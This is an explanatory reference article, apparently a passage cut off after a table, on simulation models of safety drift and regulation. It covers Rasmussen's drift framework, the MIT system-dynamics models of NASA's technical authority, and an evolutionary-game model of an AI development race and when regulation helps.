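# Simulation models of feedback between AI companies, safety teams and regulators

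## What separates a model from a metaphor

A simulation model of AI governance is a set of rules that a computer can run, describing how AI companies, their safety teams and their regulators affect one another. Researchers build these models because each group reacts to the others, and the resulting feedback loops are hard to follow in your head. Few of the methods are new. Some come from the study of industrial accidents and spaceflight, others come from the mathematics of evolution, and the most recent use language models to simulate the groups.

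In these models, the company trains AI systems and sells access to them. It has rivals, so if it spends an extra month on testing, another company may release first. The safety team consists of employees whose job is to find, report or block risks, rather than to build and ship the product. The regulator is a public body that writes or enforces rules. It usually learns late what is happening inside the company, either from the company's own reports or because something has gone wrong in public.

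These actors form a feedback loop, a chain of effects that returns to its starting point. Competition pushes the company to release. The safety team resists and wins some arguments. When it loses, the company may release a system with a serious fault, which may cause an incident that alarms the public and the regulator. The regulator then tightens the rules, and the new rules change what the company does at its next release, perhaps because the safety team can now cite a legal requirement. This loop is balancing, since it counters the change that set it off. A reinforcing loop amplifies the change instead. For example, after a year without incidents the safety team looks like an expense, so the company trims it. If the company is lucky, another year without incidents makes the next cut easier to defend.

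Safety researchers had already described this feedback loop in older industries. In the engineer Jens Rasmussen's framework, as *Designing System Reforms* summarises it, decisions by government, regulators and company managers have to reach the people doing the work, and information from those people has to travel back up. Accidents can follow when these two flows break down. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) adds that technology changes much faster than management structures do, and that legislation and regulation lag further still.

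### Likenesses, arrows and rules

Most accounts of the feedback loop describe it only by metaphor. Companies are in a "race", their standards "drift", or the industry has "captured" its regulator. These metaphors name a resemblance but don't specify quantities or rules. They are reasonable and often the starting point for a model, but they can fit almost any outcome. If companies cut their testing, that can be taken as evidence of a race, and if they don't, the race can be described as slower than people feared.

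A specified model defines its actors, variables and update rules precisely enough that someone can run it and get a definite output. A variable is a quantity that can change, such as the number of people on the safety team. An update rule computes the next value of a variable from the present values. Two people who run the same model from the same starting point get the same answer or, where the rules involve chance, the same spread of answers. The answer can be wrong, and data can show that it is. If a model predicts that safety staff will fall by a third within two years of a price war, anyone with the staff numbers can check whether they did.

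A causal-loop diagram is an intermediate step between a metaphor and a runnable model. Arrows join named variables, and each arrow carries a plus or a minus. In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson drew a set of these diagrams for recurring ways in which organisations lose control of safety. In one of them, a programme to reduce incidents makes a plant safer, but fewer incidents also dull people's awareness of danger, which makes the plant less safe. The diagram is persuasive, but its plus and minus signs can't show which effect wins or after how long, which a manager would want to know. Marais and Leveson offer their diagrams as approximations and as a quick way to start building a model, which seems right. *A Hybrid Approach to the Creation* describes the standard procedure in their field, in which modellers start with a problem, draw a causal-loop diagram as a hypothesis,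 and only then build a runnable model to test it.

### Four kinds of runnable model

A stock-and-flow model tracks quantities that accumulate, called stocks, and the rates at which they fill and drain. A safety team's backlog of unresolved findings is a stock that grows with new reports and shrinks with repairs. The method is called system dynamics, and Marais and Leveson reduce it to three building blocks: the reinforcing loop, the balancing loop and the delay. A reinforcing loop left to itself produces exponential growth or decline, which people may overlook because it starts slowly. A balancing loop acts in proportion to the gap between the present state and the desired one, so it closes the gap quickly at first and then more slowly. Delay disrupts this correction, as in their example of a helmsman in a narrow channel who turns the rudder, sees no response because the ship is heavy, turns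 it further, and then finds the ship heading for the opposite bank.

An agent-based model simulates many separate actors, each following its own rules, instead of tracking totals. One company might release whenever two rivals have done so, while another waits for its safety team to sign off. The modeller writes no rule for the industry as a whole, so the industry's behaviour results from how the actors interact. The method therefore suits cases where it matters who is connected to whom, or where companies differ too much for an average to represent them.

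In an evolutionary game, players copy strategies with higher payoffs more often, which changes each strategy's share of the population over time. Suppose that some of a hundred companies test thoroughly and the rest skip testing. If skipping has the higher payoff, companies that test tend to switch when they compare themselves with a successful company that skips, and skipping spreads. The companies in the model don't plan ahead. A setting called selection strength determines how much a difference in payoff affects which strategy a company copies, and when it is near zero, copying is close to random.

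In the newest kind of simulation, language-model agents make the choices. The modeller gives a large language model a role, such as the head of a mid-sized AI company, and an account of what has happened so far, then treats its reply as that actor's move. Such agents can bluff, bargain or draft a regulation, none of which fits easily into an equation. However, nobody has written down the update rule, so a reader can inspect the instructions given to the language model but cannot tell from them why it chose as it did. These simulations run and give a definite output, so they pass part of the test for a specified model, but their rules are not exact enough to pass all of it.

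The word "generative" causes confusion because it has two meanings in this literature. Agent-based modellers first used it for any simulation that produces a large-scale pattern from small-scale rules, so a program with two lines of rules per actor can be generative. More recently, people have used it for simulations that run on generative AI, meaning language models that produce text. A simulation can be generative in either sense without the other. For example, a simulation in which a language model plays a single regulator facing a fixed script would use generative AI but produce no large-scale pattern.

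### Rasmussen's drifting organisation

Rasmussen's picture of how organisations slide towards accidents is the best example of a metaphor turning into a model. After decades of work on industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory, he had grown dissatisfied with accident reports that blamed an operator's error. He observed that people never follow rules to the letter, so after any accident an investigator can find somebody who broke one. (Civil servants can even protest by following every rule.) He saw in the court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl "a systematic migration of organisational behaviour toward accident" under pressure to cut costs, rather than a coincidence of independent mistakes. Before the ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, the shipyard had added heavy equipment, passenger managers had let on too many people, the berths did not suit the ship, and operations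 managers had pressed for time. Each department was making reasonable savings, but none could see how the others' savings had affected the ship's stability.

Rasmussen drew this as a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and the boundary of functionally acceptable performance. Crossing the last of these means an accident. Managers push activity away from economic failure, and workers push it away from overload by looking for easier ways to do their jobs. Both push it towards the accident boundary. People also experiment constantly, so their behaviour moves about randomly, like a particle in a gas. Campaigns for "safety culture" push the other way and leave an error margin between the perceived limit and the real one. In an AI company, crossing the economic boundary might mean losing investors to a faster rival, crossing the workload boundary might mean that evaluators cannot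 keep up with the release calendar, and crossing the accident boundary might mean a release that does serious harm.

In *Going solid*, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) applied the picture to hospitals and described how the believed limit, which they call the marginal boundary, moves. Only an accident shows unambiguously where the real boundary lies, so an organisation that strays past its marginal boundary without one appears to have learned that the old limit was too strict. They call this "flirting with the margin", and sociologists have studied a closely related habit as the normalisation of deviance. The marginal boundary creeps outwards during long quiet periods and jumps back inwards after a painful accident that makes the news. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a summary of the 1997 paper, notes that the quiet periods last so long partly because of redundancy. When several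 defences guard against the same danger, breaching one of them has no visible effect.

The hospital paper adds that the danger depends on how far the organisation can move in a single step, as well as on its distance from the boundary. When every bed is full, a patient waiting for a relative to drive him home can hold up a ward bed, which in turn blocks an intensive care bed, then a place in the recovery room, and finally an operating theatre. Without the slack that used to absorb such delays, a small disturbance can carry the hospital right across the margin.

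People have found this picture useful, partly because it is easy to adapt. Craner (2024), in *TAKE FIVE for Safety*, a talk at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, relabels the economic boundary as the point where delivery of the mission fails and the workload boundary as the point where the work exceeds the available resources. Nothing in the picture rules this out. It is also unclear what the moving point represents. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), a blog post about Rasmussen's work, observes that the diagram looks like the state of one system moving through a space of possible states, while Rasmussen's comparison was with gas particles, which would suggest many people moving independently. Anyone who wants to simulate the picture has to choose between these interpretations.

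*Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) builds on an earlier stock-and-flow version by Morrison and Wears, who put everything on a single vertical axis, with high meaning safe, and merged the economic and workload boundaries into one. Nizar and colleagues separated the workload boundary again because a ship's crew feels the workload that managers ashore create. In their model, the operating point settles where safety pressure and efficiency pressure balance, and excursions carry the crew's actual practice below that point. If an excursion crosses the marginal boundary, safety pressure jumps and pulls the ship back up, but the marginal boundary then settles lower than before. If the excursion reaches the real boundary, the model records an accident.

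They then compared two shipping companies. In one, crews take shortcuts and keep quiet about them, so managers react only to the part of the excursions they can see from shore. In the other, managers see what the crew actually does. Over a hundred runs of fifteen simulated years, the first company averaged 13.1 accidents and the second 7.8, a reduction of 41%. The reduction was much the same over four years and over ten. Over one year it was 35%, but both companies averaged less than one accident per run, and the spread between runs was larger than the averages.

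The finding that better-informed managers have fewer accidents is close to an assumption of the model, because managers in it push harder against danger when they see more of it. A less obvious result is that accidents per year more than doubled as the runs got longer, from 0.40 in the one-year runs to 0.87 in the fifteen-year runs for the company with poorly informed managers. They doubled for the well-informed company too. This is probably because every run starts in balance and the marginal boundary takes time to slip. If so, a safe first year is weak evidence that a company's tenth will be safe, and good information slows the boundary's slip but doesn't stop it.

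### Two equations

A smaller case shows more plainly what the specification adds. The following two equations are this reference's own illustration and come from no published model. Let *m* be a company's safety margin, where 1 is as far from an accident as it can get and 0 is the accident itself. Let *R* be the risk that people in the company perceive. Then:

*dm/dt* = −*p* + *qR*

*dR/dt* = ((1 − *m*) − *R*) / *T*

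The first line gives the rate at which the margin changes. Competitive pressure *p* reduces the margin, and perceived risk restores it with strength *q*. This strength represents everything a company does when it is worried, from listening to its safety team to obeying its regulator. In the second line, perceived risk moves towards the true risk, 1 − *m*, with a delay *T*. Suppose time is measured in years, *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.5.

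The margin settles where neither quantity changes. At that point the first line gives *R* = *p*/*q* = 0.4, and the second gives *R* = 1 − *m*, so *m* is 0.6. If the pressure doubles to 0.4, perceived risk has to rise to 0.8 to balance it, and the margin settles at 0.2, a third of its earlier value. In general the margin settles at 1 − *p*/*q*, so no margin is left once pressure equals the strength of the response.

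The delay does not appear in that formula, but it affects how the margin approaches its resting value. For solutions that grow or shrink as *e* to the power λ*t*, λ must satisfy *T*λ² + λ + *q* = 0. The roots are complex, and the margin oscillates, whenever *T* is greater than 1/(4*q*). With *q* at 0.5, the threshold is a delay of half a year. The swings always die away, but the company still has to get through the first one. Suppose its margin is resting at 0.6 when a rival's release doubles the pressure overnight.

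| Delay *T* in years | Lowest margin on the way from 0.6 to 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 (no overshoot) |
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −0.07 |

With a four-year delay, the company has its accident just before the end of the fourth year, while it is still moving toward an equilibrium that would have been safe. The delay causes the same problem for the company's release schedule as it does for the helmsman's steering.

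A reader could infer from Rasmussen's picture that more pressure means less margin and that a counter-pressure helps, but could not derive the resting point of 0.6, the loss of two thirds or the half-year threshold. More importantly, the reader could not learn from it that delay doesn't change the final margin but does determine whether the company reaches it.

The drawing also leaves open whether there is a resting point. The equations above assume that people eventually perceive the truth. Cook and Rasmussen would doubt that, since in their account the standard itself drifts. We can model this by replacing the fixed 1 in the second line with a norm *b*, the margin people regard as proper, which drifts towards the recent margin with a delay *S* of ten years. Perceived risk is then the shortfall from a falling standard, and there is no resting point. After a short adjustment the margin shrinks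 at a steady *p*/(1 + *qS*), here one thirtieth a year, and a company that starts from 0.6 with a one-year delay in perception reaches zero after about twenty years. Both versions are fair readings of the drawing, but the company settles at a safe level in the first and eventually has an accident in the second.

### The worry about false precision

The main objection is that numbers make vague ideas look settled. The 0.2 and the 0.5 above aren't based on data, but a reader who meets "the margin settles at 0.6" a few pages later, or in somebody's slides, may well take it for a finding. The same objection applies to the ship model. Nizar and colleagues state openly that their units are dimensionless and based on assumption, that they tested only extreme scenarios, and that they aim to predict patterns of behaviour, not particular values. But people are much more likely to repeat "41% fewer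 accidents" than those caveats. On this view, the metaphor is more truthful than the model because nobody mistakes a drawing of a dot for a measurement.

Having to write down a number exposes assumptions that words can hide. Sterman (2002), writing from within system dynamics, argues in *All Models Are Wrong* that disciplined inquiry brings hidden assumptions into the open, and that modellers should be humble about their results because every model is wrong. The ship model supports his first point. Someone had to decide how many variables to write, and this revealed a real disagreement about how organisations work, namely whether workload and cost are one pressure or two. The creeping norm is another example, since two managers could agree for years that their company was "drifting" without noticing that only one of them expected the drift to stop.

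I find the reply convincing for the person who builds the model and rather less so for the person who only sees the result.

A model's builder knows which of its numbers are guesses. Readers can partly protect themselves by trusting directions and thresholds more than exact figures, and by asking whether a result holds when the guessed values change. In the two-equation model, delay does not change the resting point, whatever positive values *p* and *q* take, but the figure of 0.6 holds for only one pair of values.

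The obvious remedy is to measure the quantities and fit the model to them, but both steps are difficult. Quite different parameter values can fit the same record equally well. Measurement is hard too, as Krasnovsky (2026) Krasnovsky shows in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, which tries to make drift observable in software systems and runs into two problems. Many of the useful signals, such as effort and remaining margin, are shares of a whole, so when one rises another has to fall, and ordinary anomaly detection can confuse a harmless trade-off with a build-up of risk. The parts of the system also keep changing, which can make a monitoring scheme out of date before the rare event it was meant to catch.

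Counting incidents instead doesn't solve the problem, because the count depends on how the regulator treats the people who report. In an example from Marais and Leveson, reports of near-collisions tripled when the US Federal Aviation Administration granted immunity from prosecution to pilots who reported them, and fell to a sixth when it withdrew the immunity. A modeller who used those reports to measure the margin would have mistaken changes in reporting for changes in safety.

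## NASA's safety authority as a simulated organisation

The shipping model has one operating point and a handful of pressures that move it. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in February 2003, killing all seven crew, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a much larger stock-and-flow model of NASA. The safety staff, the managers who want more launches and the ageing spacecraft each have their own equations, so a user can strengthen the safety staff and see how the rest of the model changes. The group included Nancy Leveson, who had worked with Marais on the diagrams of recurring safety failures, and Nicolas Dulac, then a doctoral candidate.

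The board that investigated the Columbia accident blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam insulation that struck the shuttle's wing during launch. It cited budget and schedule pressure and flawed decisions by managers, as investigators had after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The board wanted NASA to have an independent technical authority with complete control over technical requirements and waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement, so that the people responsible for the launch schedule could no longer excuse themselves from the safety rules. In May 2004, the agency's chiefs of engineering and safety were still working out the details, according to Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004).

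### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as a control problem, whereas investigators have usually explained accidents as chains of events in which one failure leads to the next. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature within limits by measuring it and correcting any deviation. Similarly, people and rules keep a spacecraft or a chemical plant within safe limits, and an accident happens when their control is inadequate, even if no component has broken. This control includes budgets, procedures and shared values as well as direct orders.

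A STAMP analysis begins with constraints, such as the rule that a lander's descent engines must stay on until it reaches the ground. The analyst then maps the hierarchy that enforces them, from legislators and regulators down to managers and engineers, with the same downward and upward flows as in Rasmussen's framework. Each controller, whether a person or software, acts on its own model of the system, which may be wrong. For example, the software on Mars Polar Lander treated sensor noise as a sign that the craft had landed and shut off the engines too early.

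*Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* (Leveson, Barrett and colleagues, 2005) applies the method to an outbreak of contaminated drinking water in Walkerton, Ontario, that made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The government had closed its own water-testing laboratory, and the private laboratories that took over had no duty to tell the ministries about bacteria. The minister of health received no bad reports and believed that the water was better than it was. An AI company would have the same flaw if its release managers treated a lack of reports from an overworked evaluation team as good news.

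Leveson and colleagues at MIT had hoped to map NASA's own hierarchy in this way, but found the structure "too much of a mess" to analyse usefully. The Columbia board had already described the lines of authority in human spaceflight as confused in a "manner that almost defies explanation". The group put most of its effort into studying the pressures that wear down safety controls over time, which a fixed map can't show.

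### Nine linked sub-models

In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) started with a small model whose three main quantities were safety, complacency and success in meeting the launch schedule. Its output oscillated, with risk rising unnoticed while budget cuts and complacency reduced the safety effort. They concluded that managers should examine safety most carefully when a programme seems to be doing best. The small model was too simple for them to learn much more from it, so they built a larger one from nine sub-models, each small enough for its users to understand.

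| Sub-model | What it calculates | Main influences |
|---|---|---|
| Launch rate | Flights per year and schedule pressure | Managers' expectations, backlog of flights, delays for safety |
| Perceived success | How well senior managers think the programme is going | Successful launches, accidents |
| Safety resources | Share of the budget that goes to safety | Priority of safety against launches, schedule pressure, recent accidents |
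| Standing of safety staff | Their status, morale and influence | Managers' priorities, rewards, seniority of safety leaders |
| Knowledge and staffing | Numbers and experience of safety staff | Funding, retirement, use of contractors, status |
| Safety efforts | How well staff find, track and reduce hazards | Resources, skill, motivation, past lessons |
| Incident learning | Shares of problems that people report, investigate and fix | Fear of reporting, workload, schedule pressure |
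| Shuttle ageing | The shuttle's effective age | Launch rate, maintenance, upgrades |
| Technical risk | Frequency of anomalies and time between accidents | Shuttle's age, inspections, hazard analysis, quality of fixes |

When the safety staff lose standing in the model, good engineers are less likely to apply for safety jobs, and employees elsewhere are less likely to help with safety work. The remaining safety staff then have less skill and influence, and problems get past them.

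Outside oversight has a smaller part in the model and affects the safety budget through two indices, one for external demands for performance and one for external demands for safety. None of the nine sub-models calculates how Congress or an inspector would react to an accident, so this version leaves out much of the feedback between an organisation and its regulator.

Leveson and colleagues illustrate how such a model runs with news spreading among 100 people. If *K* people know the news, it reaches *K*(100 − *K*)/100 more people per month. The rate is 0.99 when one person knows and rises to 25 when half do, then falls because fewer people are left to tell.

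The NASA model works in the same way but has hundreds of variables. Many of its links are lookup tables, which are curves that the modellers supply. One curve sets how much perceived success lowers the priority managers give to safety. Such a curve seems hard to measure directly, so its shape probably depends a lot on the modellers' judgement.

### Pushing the limit

Leveson and colleagues call the main reinforcing loop "Pushing the Limit". After a good year for the shuttle, senior managers see the programme as more successful and expect more flights the next year, though they may not fund them. These expectations raise the target launch rate and put pressure on the schedule, so the shuttle flies more often. If those flights also succeed, managers become more confident and raise their expectations again.

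Meanwhile, risk rises. Managers come to see the shuttle as safe and routine, so they give safety less priority and money. Engineers short of time treat the symptoms of a fault but not its cause. Frequent flights age the shuttle faster unless maintenance keeps up. Years can pass before an accident, so the good record seems to justify the cuts. The engineers may be more worried than their managers because they judge risk partly by reported problems, while senior managers judge it by launches and accidents.

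In the baseline run, an accident interrupts this loop only briefly. Safety takes priority over performance, and the programme fixes more underlying causes, for about as long as the shuttle is grounded. Once flights resume, performance takes priority again. Risk dips slightly after each accident and then continues to climb.

The group also varied some of the model's settings. Heavier use of contractors made little difference to risk until NASA could no longer supervise them properly, and then risk rose steeply. This threshold would be easy to miss in a causal-loop diagram. Other results come more directly from the model's assumptions. For example, fixing only the underlying causes of problems worked better than fixing a mixture of causes and symptoms, because the model has fixed resources and the mixed strategy leaves both jobs half done.

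Their first test of the independent technical authority had a similar weakness. They represented it by assuming that respected senior people would make the safety decisions and have more power, that staff could report problems without fear, and that reviews would be unbiased. Unsurprisingly, risk was lower under these assumptions, but it still rose over time because the shuttle aged and people grew complacent. The test did not show whether a real authority could gain that respect and power and keep them.

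### Two hundred runs of the new authority

After seeing these results, NASA's Office of the Chief Engineer asked the group to analyse the risks in its actual plan. *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) describes the study, which took place in the summer of 2005. Under the plan, senior engineers known as technical warrant holders would approve technical requirements and any changes to them. They had separate budgets and managers to shield them from the launch schedule. "Trusted agents", who also worked on the projects, would help them. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, headed the authority, SpaceNews reported.

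The group began by asking how such a body could fail. It might approve something unsafe, take too long to decide, make good decisions that had no effect on the spacecraft, or block something safe. Blocking something safe counts as a failure because an authority that is too cautious loses support within NASA. The group applied these possibilities to each part of the organisation and listed 250 risks, most of which seemed important. About three quarters of them corresponded to variables in the model, so the group could rank those risks by how much the variables moved when the settings changed.

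For this study, the group replaced the sub-model for the standing of safety staff with one for the new authority. It covers the authority's credibility, its workload, the training of its agents and its ability to attract respected engineers. The group then ran the whole model 200 times, each time randomly varying the authority's input settings by up to 30% above or below their baseline values. This method, called Monte Carlo analysis, shows which results still hold when the assumed settings are somewhat wrong.

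The runs followed two patterns. In more than 75% of them, the authority's credibility quickly reached its maximum, fell somewhat as people came to see safety as a solved problem, and then levelled off. Risk stayed low for a long time. In the other runs, credibility rose quickly and then collapsed. The authority had too little money, staff or power over operational decisions, and beyond a certain point each loss of credibility led to another. Frequent accidents brought in more money for safety analysis, but by then the authority had too little credibility to make much difference. Its overwhelmed staff issued large numbers of waivers so that the shuttle could keep flying.

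Moderate differences in the simulation's settings separated the authorities that lasted from the ones that collapsed, so a little less support for such a body might make it much less effective. Early success was a poor guide to which authorities would last, since credibility rose at first in both patterns.

The group chose the 30% range, and a wider one would probably have changed the share of failures, so the 75% is not an estimate of the real authority's chance of success. Leveson and colleagues similarly say they used their earlier runs to understand what drives risk, not to calculate how likely an accident was.

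Each run lasted 1,000 months, or about 83 years, whereas the real shuttles flew for 30, so much of the quiet period in the successful runs lies beyond the real programme's lifetime. The successful runs also include a serious incident at around month 850. In their 2005 paper, Dulac and colleagues connect it with the problems of an ageing shuttle, but according to the 2007 report, they injected an incident near the end of the simulations. The incident therefore shows how a simulated authority would respond to a shock, and isn't a prediction that one would occur.

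### Looking for early warnings

NASA also wanted to know what to measure to detect rising risk. In the model, the number of problems under investigation rose at the same time as risk, which made it an earlier warning sign than the seemingly more obvious one, a growing number of waivers. Waivers accumulated noticeably only once risk was already climbing fast.

The number of incidents needing investigation depends on a balancing loop that can turn into a reinforcing one. When the number rises, the authority's staff at first work faster, close more cases and bring it back down. But the trusted agents also have project work to do. If incidents keep arriving, the agents start to cut corners, and their fixes become less effective. Faults they haven't properly fixed cause more incidents, which leave even less time for each investigation.

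The NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which was separate from the technical authority, may have been close to a backlog of this kind in 2004. It had handled 49 requests in six months, according to Government Executive, and new requests were arriving at a rate of 200 a year, about twice as fast. The centre expected to need more than its $45 million budget. These figures show that demand was exceeding capacity, but not that the centre's work got worse.

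The number of open investigations can also be low because nobody is telling the warrant holders about problems. The pilots' near-collision reports had the same defect as a measure of safety, since they rose and fell with immunity from prosecution. Dulac and colleagues suggested checking the number of investigations against an independent database of problems and using several measures together.

The modellers thought the best early sign of rising risk might be the health of the authority, since its credibility was closely related to the point at which risk rose sharply. Nobody can measure credibility directly, so they proposed watching whether the authority could still recruit excellent people. Employees know which jobs carry prestige. If strong candidates stop applying and experienced staff start to leave, managers might have time to act before risk rises. This seems more practical than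 most measures because personnel departments already hold the records, although better pay elsewhere can also draw staff away from a healthy team.

The analysis also exposed weaknesses in the authority's design. The warrant holders were protected from schedule pressure, but the trusted agents who helped them were not. Many of the safety analyses came from NASA and contractor employees outside the authority, so it was less independent than it appeared from its separate budget. The risk of a bottleneck was a reason to spread technical decisions among more people. In their earlier report, Leveson and colleagues had also suggested that an outside body could enforce safety standards, which would remove the model's link between schedule and budget pressure and a shrinking safety programme. This is the closest of the group's suggestions to regulation.

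### A second model, for building spacecraft

In 2006 the part of NASA that was developing new spacecraft asked the group for a separate model. It describes an organisation that is still designing its spacecraft, unlike the shuttle model, which describes one that flies an existing craft. The two models produce noticeably different results for the cost of safety.

The central loop in the new model is "Delays cause Pressure". Dulac and colleagues explain it with an imaginary project of 1,000 tasks over 100 months. If the project falls behind its ten tasks a month, managers apply pressure, people work faster, and the project catches up. On its own, this balancing loop keeps the project close to schedule. But prolonged pressure burns people out, and tired people make subtle mistakes that need correcting later. Pressure also takes attention and money away from safety analysis. When the analysis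 is late or poor, more designs fail to meet the safety requirements and have to be reworked, which loses some of the time that the pressure saved.

In the simulations, overly aggressive enforcement of the schedule changed the completion time by less than 2% and made the finished spacecraft much less safe. Giving safety a higher priority made the spacecraft safer and also reduced its cost, because good analysis early in the design meant less rework. Giving the safety staff more power greatly improved safety and required only slightly more time and money. Assigning respected leaders to safety work had similar effects.

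In the shuttle model, by contrast, safety competes with launches for money and time, and a manager who cuts safety usually faces no consequences for years. In the development model, managers have a selfish reason to spend on safety, at least while the design can still change. That reason is stronger when a neglected hazard causes more rework, so an organisation that could ship a flawed product and patch it cheaply would gain less from spending on safety.

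The rework part of the model came from a simulation that had already faced some hostile scrutiny. The shipbuilder Ingalls had used it in a claim against the US Navy, arguing that design changes had driven up its costs. The Navy was sceptical until it saw the model and could add its own criticisms, and the parties settled out of court in 1978.

### What the group checked the models against

For the shuttle model, the group drew on Leveson's long association with NASA, interviews with current and former employees, books, journalism, and official reports on Columbia and several failed missions. Experts on NASA and on safety culture reviewed each sub-model. The group also ran the sub-models separately to see whether they behaved sensibly. For example, safety funding should stay constant when schedule and budget pressure are removed. Such tests catch errors in the logic, but they can't establish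 that NASA's real managers respond to pressure as strongly as the simulated ones.

The model's agreement with the Columbia board's account is weak evidence for the model, because the group used the board's report as a source and knew the outcome when it drew the feedback loops. The group's published checks test whether the model's behaviour is plausible, but don't compare it statistically with NASA's past staffing, waivers or incidents.

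The development model had a more thorough review. Over three months, the group held 41 interviews with 44 NASA employees, and in 38 of them interviewees reviewed part of the model. Their comments led to changes in its structure and equations. Many of the model's numbers came from public data on budgets and staff. Someone who had not helped to build the model also took part in testing it with extreme settings, and some disputed points had little effect on the results. The review is good evidence that the model matches what people at NASA believed about their organisation, but they could all have been wrong in the same way, a risk recognised in STAMP.

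Testing the forecasts would have been harder. NASA carried out a conventional risk analysis alongside the 2005 study, and Dulac and colleagues mention a comparison between the two, but that comparison concerns the list of risks, not the simulated futures. In 2005 the group left testing its warning signs on the real organisation to later work. By 2007 it was cautioning that the model, which followed a plan from March 2005, needed updating because NASA was changing so quickly. If an agency redesigns its safety authority after a year or two, nobody can check a forecast of how the original design would have performed after ten years.

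In August 2005, seven of the 26 members of the panel that reviewed NASA's preparations to fly again described "persistent cultural symptoms" and blamed poor leadership (Harwood, *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management*, 2005). Two days later, NASA's inspector general released its own report, *Risks Associated with NASA's Plan for Technical Authority* (NASA OIG, 2005). The panel members' complaint is loose evidence for the model's picture of an organisation that soon returns to its old habits, but the modellers had built that picture from similar complaints, and many people without a model were also worried. A real test would have needed yearly figures for job applications, turnover and open investigations, collected before anyone knew which incidents would follow.

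## The AI race model and when it calls for regulation

The NASA models follow events inside one organisation and treat outside pressure largely as an input. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses an evolutionary game to study when a regulator should step in. The game instead reduces each AI company to a choice between careful and careless development, with all the pressure coming from rivals. For a short race, the paper gives two formulas that divide the possible levels of risk into three ranges, in which regulation helps, is unnecessary or does harm.

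### The rules of the race

Two companies race to complete *W* rounds of development. The first to finish wins a large prize *B*, which stands for supremacy in some field of AI, and they split it if they finish together. In each round they also share an income *b* from the products they already sell, and the faster company gets the larger share.

In each round, a company plays either safe or unsafe. Safe play costs *c* and moves the company forward at speed 1. Unsafe play costs nothing and moves it at a higher speed *s*, so a company that never plays safe needs only *W*/*s* rounds to finish. Such a company loses everything it has won with probability *p*, the setback risk. For a company that plays unsafe in half of its rounds, the risk is *p*/2.

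A company that plays unsafe is also caught with probability *f* in each round. It then earns no income for that round, and a safe rival takes the whole market. The basic model represents regulation only by this fixed probability and includes no regulator with a budget or aims. Some later models include a regulator with its own payoffs.

Companies follow one of three strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe companies behave the same way in every round. A Conditionally Safe company plays safe in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move, so it retaliates against unsafe play. Strategies of this kind are good at sustaining cooperation in other repeated games.

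### How copying produces long-run shares

Han and colleagues model a population of 100 companies, any two of which can race each other, and calculate each company's average payoff per round. Occasionally, a company compares itself with another and may adopt its strategy. If the other company earns *d* more, the probability of copying is 1/(1 + *e*^(−β*d*)), where β is the selection strength. With β at 0.1, a company copies a rival that earns 10 more with a probability of 0.73 and one that earns 50 more almost always, but it also sometimes copies a rival that earns less.

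Companies also change strategy at random, but so rarely that each new strategy either spreads to all 100 companies or dies out before the next random change. The industry therefore nearly always follows a single strategy. A formula gives the probability that a new strategy adopted by one company eventually spreads to the other 99. Applying it to every pair of strategies shows how often the industry moves from one strategy to another, and therefore the long-run share of time it spends on each.

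The payoffs in this process are expected values, which include the risk of a setback. A company deciding whether to copy a careless rival therefore accounts for a setback the rival may not have suffered yet. In Rasmussen's account and in the NASA models, by contrast, people treat a run of good luck as evidence of safety. Companies that instead copied the most successful survivors would probably be less careful than those in the race model.

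### Two thresholds for a short race

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income. With 100 rounds and a prize of 10,000, the prize is worth 100 per round, while the companies share an income of only 4 per round. The table leaves out the income and shows what a company earns per round when unsafe play is one and a half times as fast as safe play.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
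|---|---|---|
| Safe company | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe company | 150(1 − *p*) | 75(1 − *p*) |

An unsafe company that beats a safe one earns 150 per round because it collects the whole prize in two thirds of the time a safe company would need. The factor 1 − *p* is its chance of keeping the prize.

The first threshold is the setback risk, *p*, above which companies earn more if all of them are safe than if none are. Safe companies earn *B*/2*W* each and unsafe ones earn (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W*, so the threshold is 1 − 1/*s*. In the example, safe companies earn 50 each and unsafe ones earn 75(1 − *p*), which puts the threshold at about 0.33.

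The second threshold determines which strategy is more likely to take over as companies copy one another. In a large population, this is the strategy that would earn more if half the companies were safe and half unsafe. A safe company earns half a prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe company earns a whole prize against a safe rival and half a prize against an unsafe one, for a total of three halves, and earns them *s* times as fast. Safe play is therefore favored when *B*/2*W* is greater than (1 − *p*)3*sB*/2*W*, or when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 0.78 in the example.

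Conditionally Safe has the same threshold as Always Safe because, by the time a player using it retaliates, the rival is already ahead and goes on to win the prize.

The two thresholds create three zones. In what Han and colleagues call the innovation zone, below 0.33, companies play unsafe and earn more than they would if they all played safe, so a rule that forced them to be careful would reduce their welfare. In the dilemma zone, between 0.33 and 0.78, the companies would all earn more if they all played safe, but copying one another leads them to play unsafe, so regulation helps. In the compliance zone, above 0.78, the companies come to play safe without regulation.

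The boundaries move with the speed advantage, and the lower one moves a long way.

| Speed advantage *s* | All-safe industry earns more above | Safe play wins the copying above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

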